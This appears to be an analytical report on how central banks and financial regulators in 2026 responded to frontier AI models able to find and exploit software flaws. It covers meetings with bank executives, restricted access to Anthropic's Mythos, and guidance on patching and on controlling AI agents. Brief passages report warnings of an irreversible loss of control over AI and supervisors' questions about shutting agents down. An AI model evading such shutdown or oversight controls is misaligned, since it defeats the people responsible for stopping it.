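A private meeting avoids frightening depositors and lets bank chiefs admit weaknesses they would never discuss in front of investors or attackers. But word of a meeting among half a dozen famous executives is likely to get out. When it did in April, the public learned that the Treasury was worried but not what it wanted banks to do. Canada's finance ministry handled this better with a plain confirmation. An official who calls such a meeting should have a short public statement ready beforehand.

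Secrecy also leaves out uninvited firms. The 7 April meeting was for banks important to global financial stability, but a small bank may run the same software with a much smaller security team. On 15 April, two British ministers, Liz Kendall and Dan Jarvis, published an open letter to businesses, according to Insurance Journal. They wrote that Mythos was substantially better at cyber offence than any other model their government had tested, and that a generation of models was gaining the ability to find and exploit flaws.

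Warnings to banks work well when they name a model as an example but base the request on an ability, such as turning a published software patch into an attack within hours. Naming the model gives a bank's security staff something to look up and allows the claim to be checked. But a warning about one model alone soon goes out of date, and it can also serve as free advertising or look like an attack on a company that is in dispute with the government. A warning that describes only "emerging AI risks" gives a bank nothing in particular to do.

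### Urgency and reassurance

Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, balanced urgency and reassurance well in an interview on 13 May, published as the ECB's *Market fragmentation is banks' real constraint* (2026). He called Mythos Preview a "game-changer" and admitted that euro area banks could not use it, but said this was no excuse for inaction. He told banks to use the AI tools they already had to search for flaws, update their plans for severe disruption, and immediately repair even minor flaws that they used to leave for a later update. Minor flaws mattered, he said, because the model could combine several of them into a serious attack.

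Three weeks later, in the speech *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI*, Elderson (2026) said he wanted to create a sense of urgency, not alarm. He reassured listeners by pointing out that no cyber incident had yet threatened the survival of a major bank, and that banks had dealt with almost three-quarters of the weaknesses the ECB found when it tested 109 banks in 2024. He also acknowledged that some banks were still poorly prepared. This is more convincing than a general statement of readiness because listeners can see how much banks have done and how much is left.

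Bailey could not offer that kind of evidence in July, when a writer in the Daily Mail described the Bank of England's own cyber defences as unsophisticated. In *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, Bailey (2026) agreed that frontier AI was a serious matter but called the criticism "totally wrong, unfounded and dangerous". He declined to discuss the defences in detail for security reasons, which was legitimate but left readers with no evidence beyond his word.

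Officials at the same institution don't always take the same tone. In June, Lagarde compared the international effort she wanted on AI with nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Next Web (2026). A week earlier, the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, had said that models like Mythos "can be used to destroy the financial system". Such language may help persuade governments to negotiate, but a bank's technology chief can't act on it.

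In mid-April, the ECB was the quietest of the three big central banks. Its supervisors planned to raise Mythos in their regular talks with bank staff and had scheduled no special meeting with top management. The Fed had helped to summon the chief executives but then said little about it. Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, told Reuters that its cyber teams were working on "the substance of it, not the news of it". The most dramatic public remarks came from a Bank of England speaker, although the Bank also co-chaired the group that issued the calmest statement.

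By early June, the ECB had called its banks together and announced a letter to all their chief executives, and the British authorities had published a joint statement of what they expected. American Banker's *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* noted that no US financial regulator had issued comparable guidance. American examiners may have pressed banks in private. Still, the strength of the first warnings was a poor guide to what supervisors would ask for in writing two months later.

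Urgency also has a downside, which showed in November when outages at some of the biggest American banks affected thousands of customers and some people took out cash. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Bessent said the banks had been repairing their security systems and that this could cause glitches, as it had at JPMorgan. He compared the repairs to a vaccine that leaves a sore arm but builds immunity. The explanation was helpful, but it would have served customers better before the outages. Officials who tell banks to patch faster should expect some patches to fail and warn customers in advance.

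### Altman's warning about voiceprints

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave an earlier warning without naming a model, at a Fed conference on capital rules for large banks on 22 July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he predicted a "significant impending fraud crisis" because AI could now imitate a person's voice. He was alarmed that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint, which identifies a customer by the sound of their voice, as authority to move money.

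Altman warned about a weak control rather than a dangerous product. A bank could check the claim by cloning an employee's voice with ordinary tools and seeing whether the clone fooled its own telephone system, without access to a secret model. The warning also stayed relevant as new models appeared. Altman's company had an interest in how people saw AI, but this mattered little because any bank could run the test itself.

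The Fed's Michelle Bowman, who was moderating the discussion, gave the official response that day, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of AI fraud crisis 'very soon'*. She suggested that the Fed might explore partnerships on the problem, according to Rapid City Post's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warns of AI voice fraud crisis in banking* (2025). Her suggestion set no date for banks to stop using voiceprints, and it is hard to trace later changes to a single remark. But a supervisor can still ask each bank which payments a customer can authorise by voice alone, and when it will end the practice.

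### Answers to the warnings of autumn 2026

In September the warnings turned to existential risk. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and another Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI would eliminate humanity within a decade above 10%. Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on developers to slow down and said the US government would need to help coordinate safety standards and make them binding.

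Bessent answered these warnings himself. On 21 September he said that the government would not give the companies a "liability shield" and that they could "slow down any time they want to" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). In October he went further, saying that "alarmism without solutions" was not leadership (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

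Bessent has a good point about liability, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has more reason to be careful. But he did not address the developers' main difficulty: a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival. His own position has the same problem, since he also said in the October interview that America could not lose its lead to China.

Bessent's most practical response was diplomatic. He leads the administration's dealings with China, and in September he and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed rogue AI agents and attacks by non-state groups. The United States planned to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents. In November, after President Trump met President Xi, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military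 Action, Bessent Says*. These steps don't make banks safer by themselves, but an early warning of an incident could give banks time to react.

Bailey addressed the fear of losing control more directly. At the end of August he wrote to finance ministers and central bank governors, warning that many countries had no procedures for managing the release of frontier models, The Week's *The AI bubble and warnings of doom* reports. In an article published on 30 September about models that help to improve themselves, he argued that society must keep the ability to intervene, and proposed starting with rigorous testing before and after a model's release. More formal regulation might follow, Ingham reports.

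Bailey had taken a very different position in October 2025, when he told "alarmists" that everyone had a responsibility to solve such problems "rather than just broadcast them", according to MLex's *BOE's Bailey calls for 'pragmatic' approach to AI* (2025). By the time Bessent made almost the same complaint a year later, Bailey was raising the alarm himself. He offered a first step towards a solution, but the Bank of England cannot make Anthropic or OpenAI carry out the tests he wants.

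### What a meeting can achieve

A meeting with chief executives can bring a problem to the attention of the people who control budgets within a day. Each executive also learns that competitors have heard the same message, which makes it easier to approve an expensive repair or a planned interruption to services. If officials ask good questions, they find out which banks are struggling. But the meeting creates no legal duties, and busy people soon move on to the next problem.

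A meeting has probably achieved nothing if, a month later, nobody can say who is responsible for the next step, when it is due or what evidence will show it has been done. The three main meetings of the spring look quite different from one another on this test.

| Meeting | Next step announced | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury and Fed, 7 April | None made public at the time | A cybersecurity roundtable on 1 May; no US guidance comparable to the ECB's by late May |
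| CMORG, 22 April | Another meeting in early May, with more firms | A webinar on 14 May and guidance by early June |
| ECB and its banks, late May | A letter to every chief executive, then checks on individual banks | The letter went out in July |

The effect of the American meeting is the hardest to judge. *ECB Urges Banks to Quickly Prepare for AI-Assisted Cyberattacks* (Burger and Becker, 2026) reports that in mid-May large US banks were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos had found. The meeting may have encouraged them, but their access to the model is a more likely cause, because it gave them a list of weaknesses to fix.

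The meeting also depended heavily on two people, and one of them, Powell, was no longer the Fed's chair by late June. FedScoop reported that Kevin Warsh, the nominee to replace him, told senators in April that the Fed should be proactive about cyber risks from AI. A new chair may well share Powell's concern, but he can follow up on promises that bankers made in private only if someone wrote them down.

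The remedy is mostly routine follow-up. Before the bankers leave, the official could ask each bank to name one executive who will report within 30 days how long the bank took to install its last ten urgent repairs. Three months later, the official could ask for the same figure again. If it hasn't improved, the official knows the meeting didn't work and it's time to use a stronger tool.

Legislators can also force officials to follow up. After the House of Commons Treasury Committee wrote to Bailey in June, he had to set out his evidence in writing. In the Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, addressed to the committee's chair, he explained that the models had improved most in the length and complexity of the software tasks they could complete, and named GPT-5.5 as another example. The letter was far easier for the committee to question him about later than a remark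 at Columbia University.

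## Getting access to the model

After the April warnings, several large American banks could run Mythos Preview on their own software, but banks in the euro area could not. Euro area supervisors had to rely on other people's accounts of what the model could do. A bank with access may find a flaw before an attacker does. A supervisor with access can check a developer's claims and judge whether a bank that reports few flaws is secure or has not looked hard enough.

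In late April the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, called on the EU to demand access to the model. It argued that European banks could not realistically test themselves against an attacker who had the model unless they had it too, The Next Web reports. The ECB was meanwhile calling banks' chief risk officers to ask how they were preparing, but their answers did not show whether the preparations would work. The Bundesbank's argument was good but less urgent than it sounded, because most attackers did not have the model either while Anthropic restricted it. The danger was that attackers would get something similar before European banks had used the time to look for flaws.

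### How Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with 11 outside partners. Most were technology companies such as Microsoft, Google and Cisco, and JPMorgan Chase was the only bank, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. ASIS International quotes a statement by JPMorgan's security chief, Pat Opet, who called the project a chance to evaluate the tools "on our own terms".

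For a large bank, the main barrier was getting Anthropic's approval, not the price. Anthropic charged $25 for each million tokens the model read and $125 for each million it wrote. At about ten tokens a line, reading 100 million lines of code once would cost $25,000. A real search goes over the same code many times and costs far more, but a large bank could still afford it.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, once they met its security requirements. Anthropic said it chose organisations whose software many others depend on (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The new members came from industries such as power, water and healthcare, and many supplied software to other organisations.

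OpenAI restricts what a user may do with a model more than who may use it. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February, security staff who prove their identity get fewer refusals when they ask for help with legitimate defensive work. Crisanto and colleagues report that OpenAI extended the programme to GPT-5.5 in May. OpenAI also offered a version called GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected organisations that protect critical infrastructure. It intended this version to be more willing to carry out security tasks, but not much more capable than the public model.

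A bank outside OpenAI's programme can therefore still use the ordinary model, while a bank outside Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview at all. The drawback of OpenAI's approach is that it depends on safeguards to prevent misuse by everyone outside the programme. OpenAI has also moved towards Anthropic's method at times, as when it first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the US government who they were.

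### Who had access, and when

Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The record therefore depends partly on press reports.

| Date in 2026 | Access to Anthropic's restricted models |
|---|---|
| 7 April | JPMorgan Chase is a launch partner; Britain's AISI is among the first bodies outside the US to test the model |
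| Late April | Several large US banks have access; Anthropic plans to admit European and British banks "soon" |
| 2 June | The new members reportedly include the New York Stock Exchange, the bank messaging network Swift and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Mythos 5 for all customers after the US export control order |
| 26 June | The US government lets about 100 vetted US organisations, including banks, use Mythos 5 again |
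| July | Euro-area and British banks still lack access |
| 10 September | ENISA is testing Mythos 5; neither ENISA nor AISI has the newer Mythos 5.1 |

The April promise came from three people familiar with Anthropic's plans, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail (2026). It went unfulfilled for months. On 7 July, when the ECB wrote to bank chief executives about AI-enabled attacks, Cyprus Mail reported that access limits still excluded euro-area banks. A week later, Seers reported in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that British banks could not use the model either.

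ENISA's experience shows why being on an access list is weak evidence of having access. Anthropic proposed admitting the agency in late May, and the two then argued for months about the type and scope of its access. The US order of 12 June complicated the talks, and foreign institutions' access to Mythos stayed uncertain even after the US government eased its restrictions. When ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, Anthropic already had a newer version that it did not share with the agency, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

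ENISA's access did not extend to euro-area banks. In mid-October, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reported that European banks and regulators were frustrated by the limited access they had received that year and feared that American banks would see new models first. There was still no public sign that the exclusion had ended. Individual banks may have joined since, especially after Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 to verified organisations in November, but an official would need to ask them to be sure.

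Europe did have access to some leading models. La Gazette France's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos* notes that ENISA already had OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra. The dispute was about one company's strongest product, and it mattered most in the spring, when that product had fewer rivals.

### Whether the restriction favours large American firms

Anthropic says it is restricting the model to give defenders a head start. In its launch announcement, it warned that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. In June it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. If defenders use that time well, they can repair many of the worst flaws before most attackers can find them. A small group is also more secure, because each new member adds staff, accounts and computers through which the model could leak.

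Critics reply that the head start went mainly to American firms. The ESRB warned that restrictions on the most advanced features could give financial firms outside the EU a significant competitive advantage. *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026) reports that the ECB's letter also went to the European units of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley. The ECB was therefore asking for the same work from banks whose parent companies might already have used the model and from local rivals that had never had access to it. Small American banks have a similar complaint, because places in the programme went first to firms with large security teams.

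The need for a head start justifies a small group, but it does not explain why the group should be mostly American. Anthropic's choice is easiest to defend for companies such as Microsoft, because a repair to a widely used product also protects a bank in Frankfurt. It is harder to defend for banks, because when JPMorgan repairs software it wrote for itself, the direct benefit goes mainly to JPMorgan and its customers. The largest euro-area banks also seem to meet Anthropic's own test, since an attack on their systems could affect millions of people.

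Anthropic accepted that the restriction could not be permanent. It wrote on 2 June that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools, but that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Just a week later, it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards. Officials negotiating for access should therefore treat a developer's timetable as a rough guess and avoid basing their advice to banks on it.

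### What a bank or supervisor can do without access

A bank can ask the developer for access and, if it gets it, use the model to search code that nobody else will search for it, such as the old programs that run its accounts. A supervisor can ask on behalf of a whole banking sector, which gives it more influence than a single bank. But the European talks took more than three months and gave one agency access to a model that was no longer the newest.

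An authority may get a briefing more quickly than access to the model. In May Anthropic agreed to discuss Mythos with Andrew Bailey in his role as chair of the Financial Stability Board, according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026). Such a briefing can inform many countries about the threat at once, but the developer decides what to reveal, and an authority cannot use the briefing to find flaws in a particular bank's systems.

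Getting access through a national AI institute gives officials an independent check on the model. AISI has the staff to test models properly and publishes results that supervisors in other countries can use. Using a national institute is also cheaper than building a laboratory inside every central bank. The European Commission plans its own testing capacity for 2027 and wants to work with ENISA on a secure place to test AI for cybersecurity.

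But an institute also depends on the developer's cooperation. AISI tested the original Mythos but did not receive Mythos 5.1. ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026) reports that a British government source told the Financial Times they feared this would happen again. A finance ministry that relies on its national institute should ask which version the institute has tested, and have another source of evidence ready.

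Banks can also pool what they learn. In a speech on 24 June, Therese McCarthy Hockey of Australia's APRA said she expected organisations with early access to share their findings with peers and suppliers. APRA had begun holding roundtables with the markets regulator, ASIC, and the country's signals intelligence agency, and had invited major service providers and payment companies. Some of Australia's largest financial institutions offered to lend technical expertise to smaller ones. In August, ASIC and APRA again stressed sharing threat intelligence and said common dependencies also needed to be mapped.

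Pooling findings works best for flaws in shared software and for lessons about method, such as which instructions to the model produced useful results. It helps little with a bank's own code. A shared list of unfixed flaws would also help an attacker, so a bank should normally tell the software's maker first and, until a fix is ready, give other banks only the details they need to protect themselves.

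The last possibility is to use models already on sale, as Elderson told euro-area banks to do in May. This lets a bank start at once. Crisanto and colleagues note that the older Claude Opus 4.6 could already find unknown flaws in complex software, which is the first skill a defender needs. In June Anthropic was also selling Claude Security, which used its public models to search code and suggest repairs.

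A weaker model still leaves a bank at a disadvantage. It may miss some flaws, and if it cannot show that a flaw leads to a working attack, the bank's staff have to work out whether the flaw is urgent. Some of the cheapest models are Chinese, and American regulators were asking banks in October whether they used Chinese-developed technology. A bank can keep its code private by running a downloadable Chinese model on its own computers, but it will probably have to justify the choice.

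It makes sense for most banks to start with a model that is already available and join a sharing group while their supervisor negotiates for a better one. Waiting for the best model would waste the months the restriction was supposed to give them.

### More flaws than firms can fix

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)'s review of several British firms, published on 2 September (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026), suggests that access may not be the main problem. Firms told the FCA that they were finding vulnerabilities faster than they could respond to them. Models produced many results that were technically possible but hard to confirm or rank. Even after experts discarded a large share, the remaining genuine flaws could put heavy pressure on the people who had to repair them.

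Suppose a model reports 200 possible flaws a week in a bank's systems and specialists dismiss 150. If engineers can safely repair 30 of the rest, the list of unrepaired flaws grows by 20 a week. A stronger model would lengthen the list faster, so the bank would do better to hire engineers, test repairs more quickly or retire an old system that produces many of the flaws.

The firms also said the choice of model mattered less than what surrounded it, which the FCA calls the "harness". This includes specialist tools, limits on what the model may access, information about which systems support essential services, and people who can check the results. Some firms began with small trials to find bottlenecks. Others changed how they ranked repairs, considering the damage a chain of minor flaws could do as well as each flaw's severity score.

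The FCA's evidence is limited because it relies on firms' own reports and does not include the number of firms or any repair times. British banks lacked Mythos in July, so some of the firms that played down the choice of model may never have tried the strongest one. But Anthropic, which has an incentive to stress the value of its model, reached a similar conclusion in June, when it said that the bottleneck was now in checking, disclosing and repairing the flaws its partners had found.

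When a bank asks for help getting access, a supervisor can apply this finding by first asking how many serious flaws the bank already knows about and how long they have gone unfixed. If the list is long and growing, fixing those flaws is more urgent than joining Glasswing.

### Access that another government can withdraw

A bank that does get access becomes dependent on the model, which exposes it to the sovereign access risk that worries APRA. McCarthy Hockey illustrated this risk with the events of June, when the American order cut off Australian organisations that Anthropic had just admitted. She took no view on whether the American decision was right. She argued that boards should treat a frontier model like any other critical supplier and ask who controls access, what data the model handles, and what the bank will do if the model becomes unavailable.

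The ESRB sees the same problem for the whole EU. Only one of the leading AI providers used by the EU's financial sector, the French company Mistral, has its headquarters in the Union. The board fears that governments could use access as leverage in a dispute, much as they already restrict advanced computer chips. It also thinks that unequal access could become permanent, and that a lasting weakness in cyber defence could raise European banks' funding costs and drive business elsewhere. *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), the press release for the ESRB's July warning, calls on the EU to build up its own capacity and "strategic autonomy".

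That would take years and a great deal of money, and finance authorities control little of either. The danger may also be smaller than the ESRB suggests, as long as downloadable models stay only some months behind the best. If a government withdraws a model, banks then lose several months of progress and can switch to a downloadable model that is nearly as good. But this helps little during an attack if a bank has never tried the replacement.

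American banks face a similar risk. The June suspension covered them too, and even the vetted American organisations waited two weeks to get Mythos 5 back. A contract with a second American developer would help if Anthropic had an outage, but might not if the US government restricted both companies.

How much a bank needs to prepare for losing access to the model depends on what it uses the model for. A bank that uses it to search old code for flaws once a quarter can manage without it for a few weeks, but one that uses it to sort security alerts through the night needs a tested replacement or enough trained staff to do the work by hand. The simplest test is to switch the model off for a day and see what stops. By October supervisors were asking euro-area banks to map where they and their suppliers used AI, and to make sure they could shut systems down and restart them in a controlled way.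 One person familiar with the supervisors' thinking told Reuters that some firms still had significant gaps.

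## Issuing guidance without new rules

While banks argued over access to the model, most authorities wrote to financial firms about duties the firms already had. In September, the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports supervisors, published the fullest comparison of these letters and statements, a paper by Crisanto and colleagues. They found that authorities wanted firms to act with more urgency on existing rules for cyber security and operational resilience (keeping essential services running, or restoring them quickly). None of the authorities had written separate cyber rules for AI.

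### The Financial Stability Institute's survey

Crisanto and colleagues compared what authorities in 11 jurisdictions had published, including letters, speeches and a press conference. Nearly all the authorities wanted boards to take charge of cyber risk, and wanted firms to patch faster and recover sooner after a successful attack. Many also asked firms to examine their suppliers and share information about threats. Crisanto and colleagues conclude that the necessary controls are familiar, but that firms now have to carry them out much faster.

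They make a partial exception for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. A firm that uses agents also needs a list of those agents, records of what they do, limits on the systems they can reach, human approval for important actions and a reliable way to stop them.

The survey covers selected authorities that had published something, so it cannot show how common guidance is worldwide. China, India and Switzerland, for example, have no entry. It also cannot capture what examiners asked banks in private, and it does not measure whether any bank changed its behaviour. The American entry consists of a speech and testimony by one Federal Reserve official, which is much less than Hong Kong's circular and task force. New York State appears only in a footnote.

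The table below relies mainly on the survey. The entries for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, come from Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026) and the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). None of these documents created a new legal requirement.

| Authority | Date in 2026 | What it issued | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
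| UK: Bank of England, FCA and Treasury | 15 May | Joint statement | Restates existing expectations |
| Australia: APRA and ASIC | 30 April, 8 May, August | A letter from each, then a joint checklist for boards | Advice and expectations |
| Canada: banking supervisor (OSFI) | By September | Two bulletins on technology risk | Points to consider |
| Hong Kong: Monetary Authority | June | Circular to banks; task force | Reminder to review existing controls |
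| Singapore: Monetary Authority | By September | Task force with the banks' association | None; it is to develop guidance |
| Japan: Financial Services Agency and Bank of Japan | By September | Public-private group; joint request for short-term measures | Formal request |
| South Africa: Reserve Bank | By September | Letter to the industry | Expectations |
| New York State: Department of Financial Services | By September | Guidance for periods of heightened threat | Measures to consider |
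| US: Federal Reserve | 1 May, 4 June | Speech; testimony to Congress | None |
| US: OCC | 7 May, 4 November | Risk report; framework for examiners | None for banks, but examiners may use the framework |

Hong Kong and Japan combined written advice with a public-private group, while the survey lists only a group for Singapore. In a circular, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to assume that attackers could work at machine speed and to check whether their defences would still hold. Public and private experts exchange intelligence through its Task Force on AI-Driven Cyber Risks. The authority is also working with banks on a new way to test how well they recover from an attack, which could eventually show whether they acted on the circular.

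In Singapore, the task force will help develop the guidance. The banks know which measures are practical but also have a reason to keep the guidance undemanding. Japan's group includes technology firms, which is useful because banks often can't fix a flaw until the software's maker issues a patch.

### The British statement of 15 May

The FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury said in their joint statement that current models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. That claim was stronger than the UK AI Security Institute's tests supported, since the best model still failed in four of ten attempts to take over an undefended network. But most of what the authorities then asked of firms would be sensible even if the models were somewhat weaker.

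They asked boards and senior managers to understand the risks well enough to set direction and oversee the staff who manage those risks. Spending should reflect the threat, particularly where a firm runs systems that their makers no longer support. Those systems may never receive another patch, so a board may have to pay to replace them. Firms should also consider whether they have suitable insurance.

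The authorities said firms should be able to rank and patch flaws "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale", using automation where appropriate, while controlling the risk that a hurried patch causes an outage. They gave no number of days for this. CMORG's June guidance was more specific, warning that firms might sometimes have only hours.

The authorities wanted firms to know which outside applications, services and code libraries they depend on, including open-source software. They also wanted firms to be ready to deal with many flaws that other people find. For example, if a software company scans its product with a frontier model and issues 50 patches in a week, every bank that uses the product has to test and install them.

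To limit the damage from an attack, firms should restrict access to their networks and protect their data. They should also consider automated defences that can respond as fast as an AI-driven attack. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) advised its clients to write down why they had or had not adopted such defences.

The passage on recovery is the thinnest. Firms should be able to recover quickly, and should read the effective practices that the Bank and the two regulators published in October 2025. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that those practices came mainly from large, complex firms. The most advanced firms measured the disruption they could tolerate by the value and volume of business affected as well as by time. The advice is useful, but it predates Mythos Preview by six months.

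In a footnote, the authorities wrote that the statement was "not intended to introduce new expectations" and only reinforced existing messages. They also wrote that firms "need to take action". These positions are compatible because the rules require firms to be resilient without specifying how fast they must patch. A monthly patching schedule may have been good enough when attackers needed weeks to exploit a flaw, but it could now fall short of the same rules. Baker McKenzie told firms not to dismiss the statement, since supervisors would judge their controls against a more demanding threat.

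The footnote probably also saved time. When the British authorities proposed more detailed expectations in November, they gave firms more than three months to comment.

### How guidance acquires force

An authority cannot fine a bank just for ignoring guidance. But an examiner can ask how the bank meets the underlying rule and use the guidance to judge the answer. If the answer is poor, the supervisor can record a weakness and require the bank to fix it. If the bank later has a serious incident, investigators can cite the guidance as evidence of what a careful bank would have done.

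In Britain, this can also affect individual senior managers, who have a personal duty to take reasonable steps to control the part of the business they run. According to A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026), regulators say they judge those steps by the circumstances at the time, without hindsight. A public warning becomes part of those circumstances, so a manager can no longer say the danger was unknown.

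The law firm describes a case in which the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) found that a senior manager had not taken reasonable steps when he or she relied on a supplier's confirmations that were partly statements of intent. The PRA applied existing duties, so a manager who accepts a software supplier's word that it is "ready for frontier AI" could face the same finding.

Suppose an attacker enters a British bank through a flaw whose patch has been available for six weeks, and investigators ask the technology chief what changed after 15 May. She has a reasonable defence, even though the attack succeeded, if she asked how long repairs were taking, found a backlog and hired engineers to reduce it, but a weak one if she only forwarded the statement to her staff.

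A&O Shearman sensibly advises managers to keep records of what they knew, challenged and decided. But managers worried about personal liability may spend more effort on these records than on making repairs.

The British authorities have since made their expectations more specific. On 19 November they published draft guidance on cyber resilience for banks, insurers, market infrastructure and some other firms. It still contains no new rules, but the authorities say they intend to use it in supervision and enforcement. They expect boards to receive information on backlogs of unpatched flaws, and firms to measure themselves against a framework from the National Cyber Security Centre.

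Just before publication, the PRA's chief executive, Katharine Braddick, said the PRA would give these issues materially greater weight in its supervision, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026). The authorities' cost estimates assume that some firms will find gaps and need to fix them. The authorities put their advice on AI in a separate paper that sets no expectations, so that they can update it as the technology changes.

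### American supervisors ask questions

American officials described the threat in strong terms but asked less of banks in writing. On 4 June, the Fed's Michelle Bowman told Congress that frontier models had dramatically accelerated the discovery of flaws in critical infrastructure, including banks. She also wanted banks to stay free to adopt AI in ways that suited their business. In her 1 May speech, she had asked supervisors to keep up with developments, coordinate across government and review their approach in light of the industry's views. Most of these tasks were for officials and would have given a bank's technology chief little to act on.

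On 17 April, ten days after the Mythos announcement, the Fed, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their 2011 guidance on the models that banks use. They left out generative AI and AI agents, which they called "novel and rapidly evolving", although banks needed help with both. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), complained that bankers would have to work out the most difficult questions themselves. The agencies had presumably drafted most of the text before Mythos appeared, but rapid change is a weak reason to leave these technologies out, since guidance is supposed to be more flexible than rules.

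By October the same three agencies were questioning banks of all sizes, in writing and in conversation, according to the Reuters report in Khaleej Times. They asked what limits banks put on AI agents, who approves and monitors their actions, and whether a bank could trace an agent's past decisions and shut the agent down. People familiar with the inquiries said the regulators were still gathering information and "not yet being prescriptive".

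Questions like these can change behaviour before anyone writes a standard. A bank that has to explain how it would stop an agent must first find out who has the authority and the technical means to do it. But the report relies on unnamed sources, and the agencies declined to comment, so outsiders don't know how many banks received the questions or what happened to those that answered poorly.

On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners an AI supervisory framework. It calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order that introduced the term. The framework has 16 components under six headings (purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance), according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026).

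The OCC ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm an AI system could do rather than to its sophistication. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers. The lowest covers systems that humans control and that expose no customer or financial data. The highest covers systems that act with significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances. An assistant that helps staff draft routine memos would probably be near the bottom, while an agent that can move customers' money would probably be near the top.

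The OCC states that the framework sets no requirements or expectations for banks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. Still, Jones Day expects examiners to refer to the framework in coming examinations, and a bank that has read it can guess many of their questions. The framework is formally weaker than the British draft, but it may affect examinations sooner because examiners already have it.

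The framework covers the AI that banks use themselves, while the British authorities wrote mainly about the AI that attackers use. A bank could therefore satisfy an OCC examiner about its AI agents and still take too long to patch its payment system.

At a House committee hearing on 1 December, Bowman said the Fed worked "very closely" with firms to understand how they use AI to find and patch flaws. Most of the exchange was about the agencies' own defences, because an intruder had just broken into systems at the Treasury's financial crimes unit. Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, doubted that the regulators took cyber threats seriously enough and criticised their rollback of safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*. Bowman could have answered her better with figures on how fast banks were patching.

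### The argument over guidance and rules

One argument for guidance is its speed. APRA and the British authorities wrote to firms within six weeks of the Mythos announcement, when a new rule would barely have reached drafting. The British statement named no model, so it still applied when OpenAI released the more capable GPT-6 Astra in September. A small insurer and a global bank could also follow the same advice in different ways.

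They can also argue that the old advice was good. Crisanto and colleagues note that international standards already cover most of what a bank must do, and standard controls could have closed many of the gaps exploited in the attack on Mexican government agencies. A rigid rule might even do harm. If the law required every bank to install urgent patches within 24 hours, some would install them untested, and customers would suffer any resulting outages. The FCA's Nikhil Rathi said in November that "our response shouldn't always be more rules", and that firms had asked for clarity about what good resilience looks like, according to LBC's *Financial regulators clarify cyber resilience expectations as threats grow* (2026).

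Critics can answer that many organisations have not followed good advice that has been available for years. Their best evidence is Verizon's finding that organisations fully repaired a smaller share of critical flaws in 2025 than in 2024. Telling such organisations to do the same things faster may have little effect. If the guidance sets no deadline, an executive choosing between an expensive new recovery system and a project that earns money this year may reasonably decide to postpone the recovery system.

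Those figures cover organisations in general, whereas banks have supervisors who can check on them. Banks have a better record of fixing the weaknesses the ECB found in its 2024 tests, but a supervisor had tested each bank and given it a list of things to fix. This is evidence for guidance with follow-up, but little evidence that a letter alone would work.

The underlying rules do carry penalties, but it is hard to prove that a bank's defences were inadequate until something has gone wrong. A fine two years after an attack may prompt other banks to improve their defences, but it doesn't help customers who could not reach their money. The lack of a deadline is easier to fix. In July, the ECB used existing law to ask banks for plans by the end of October.

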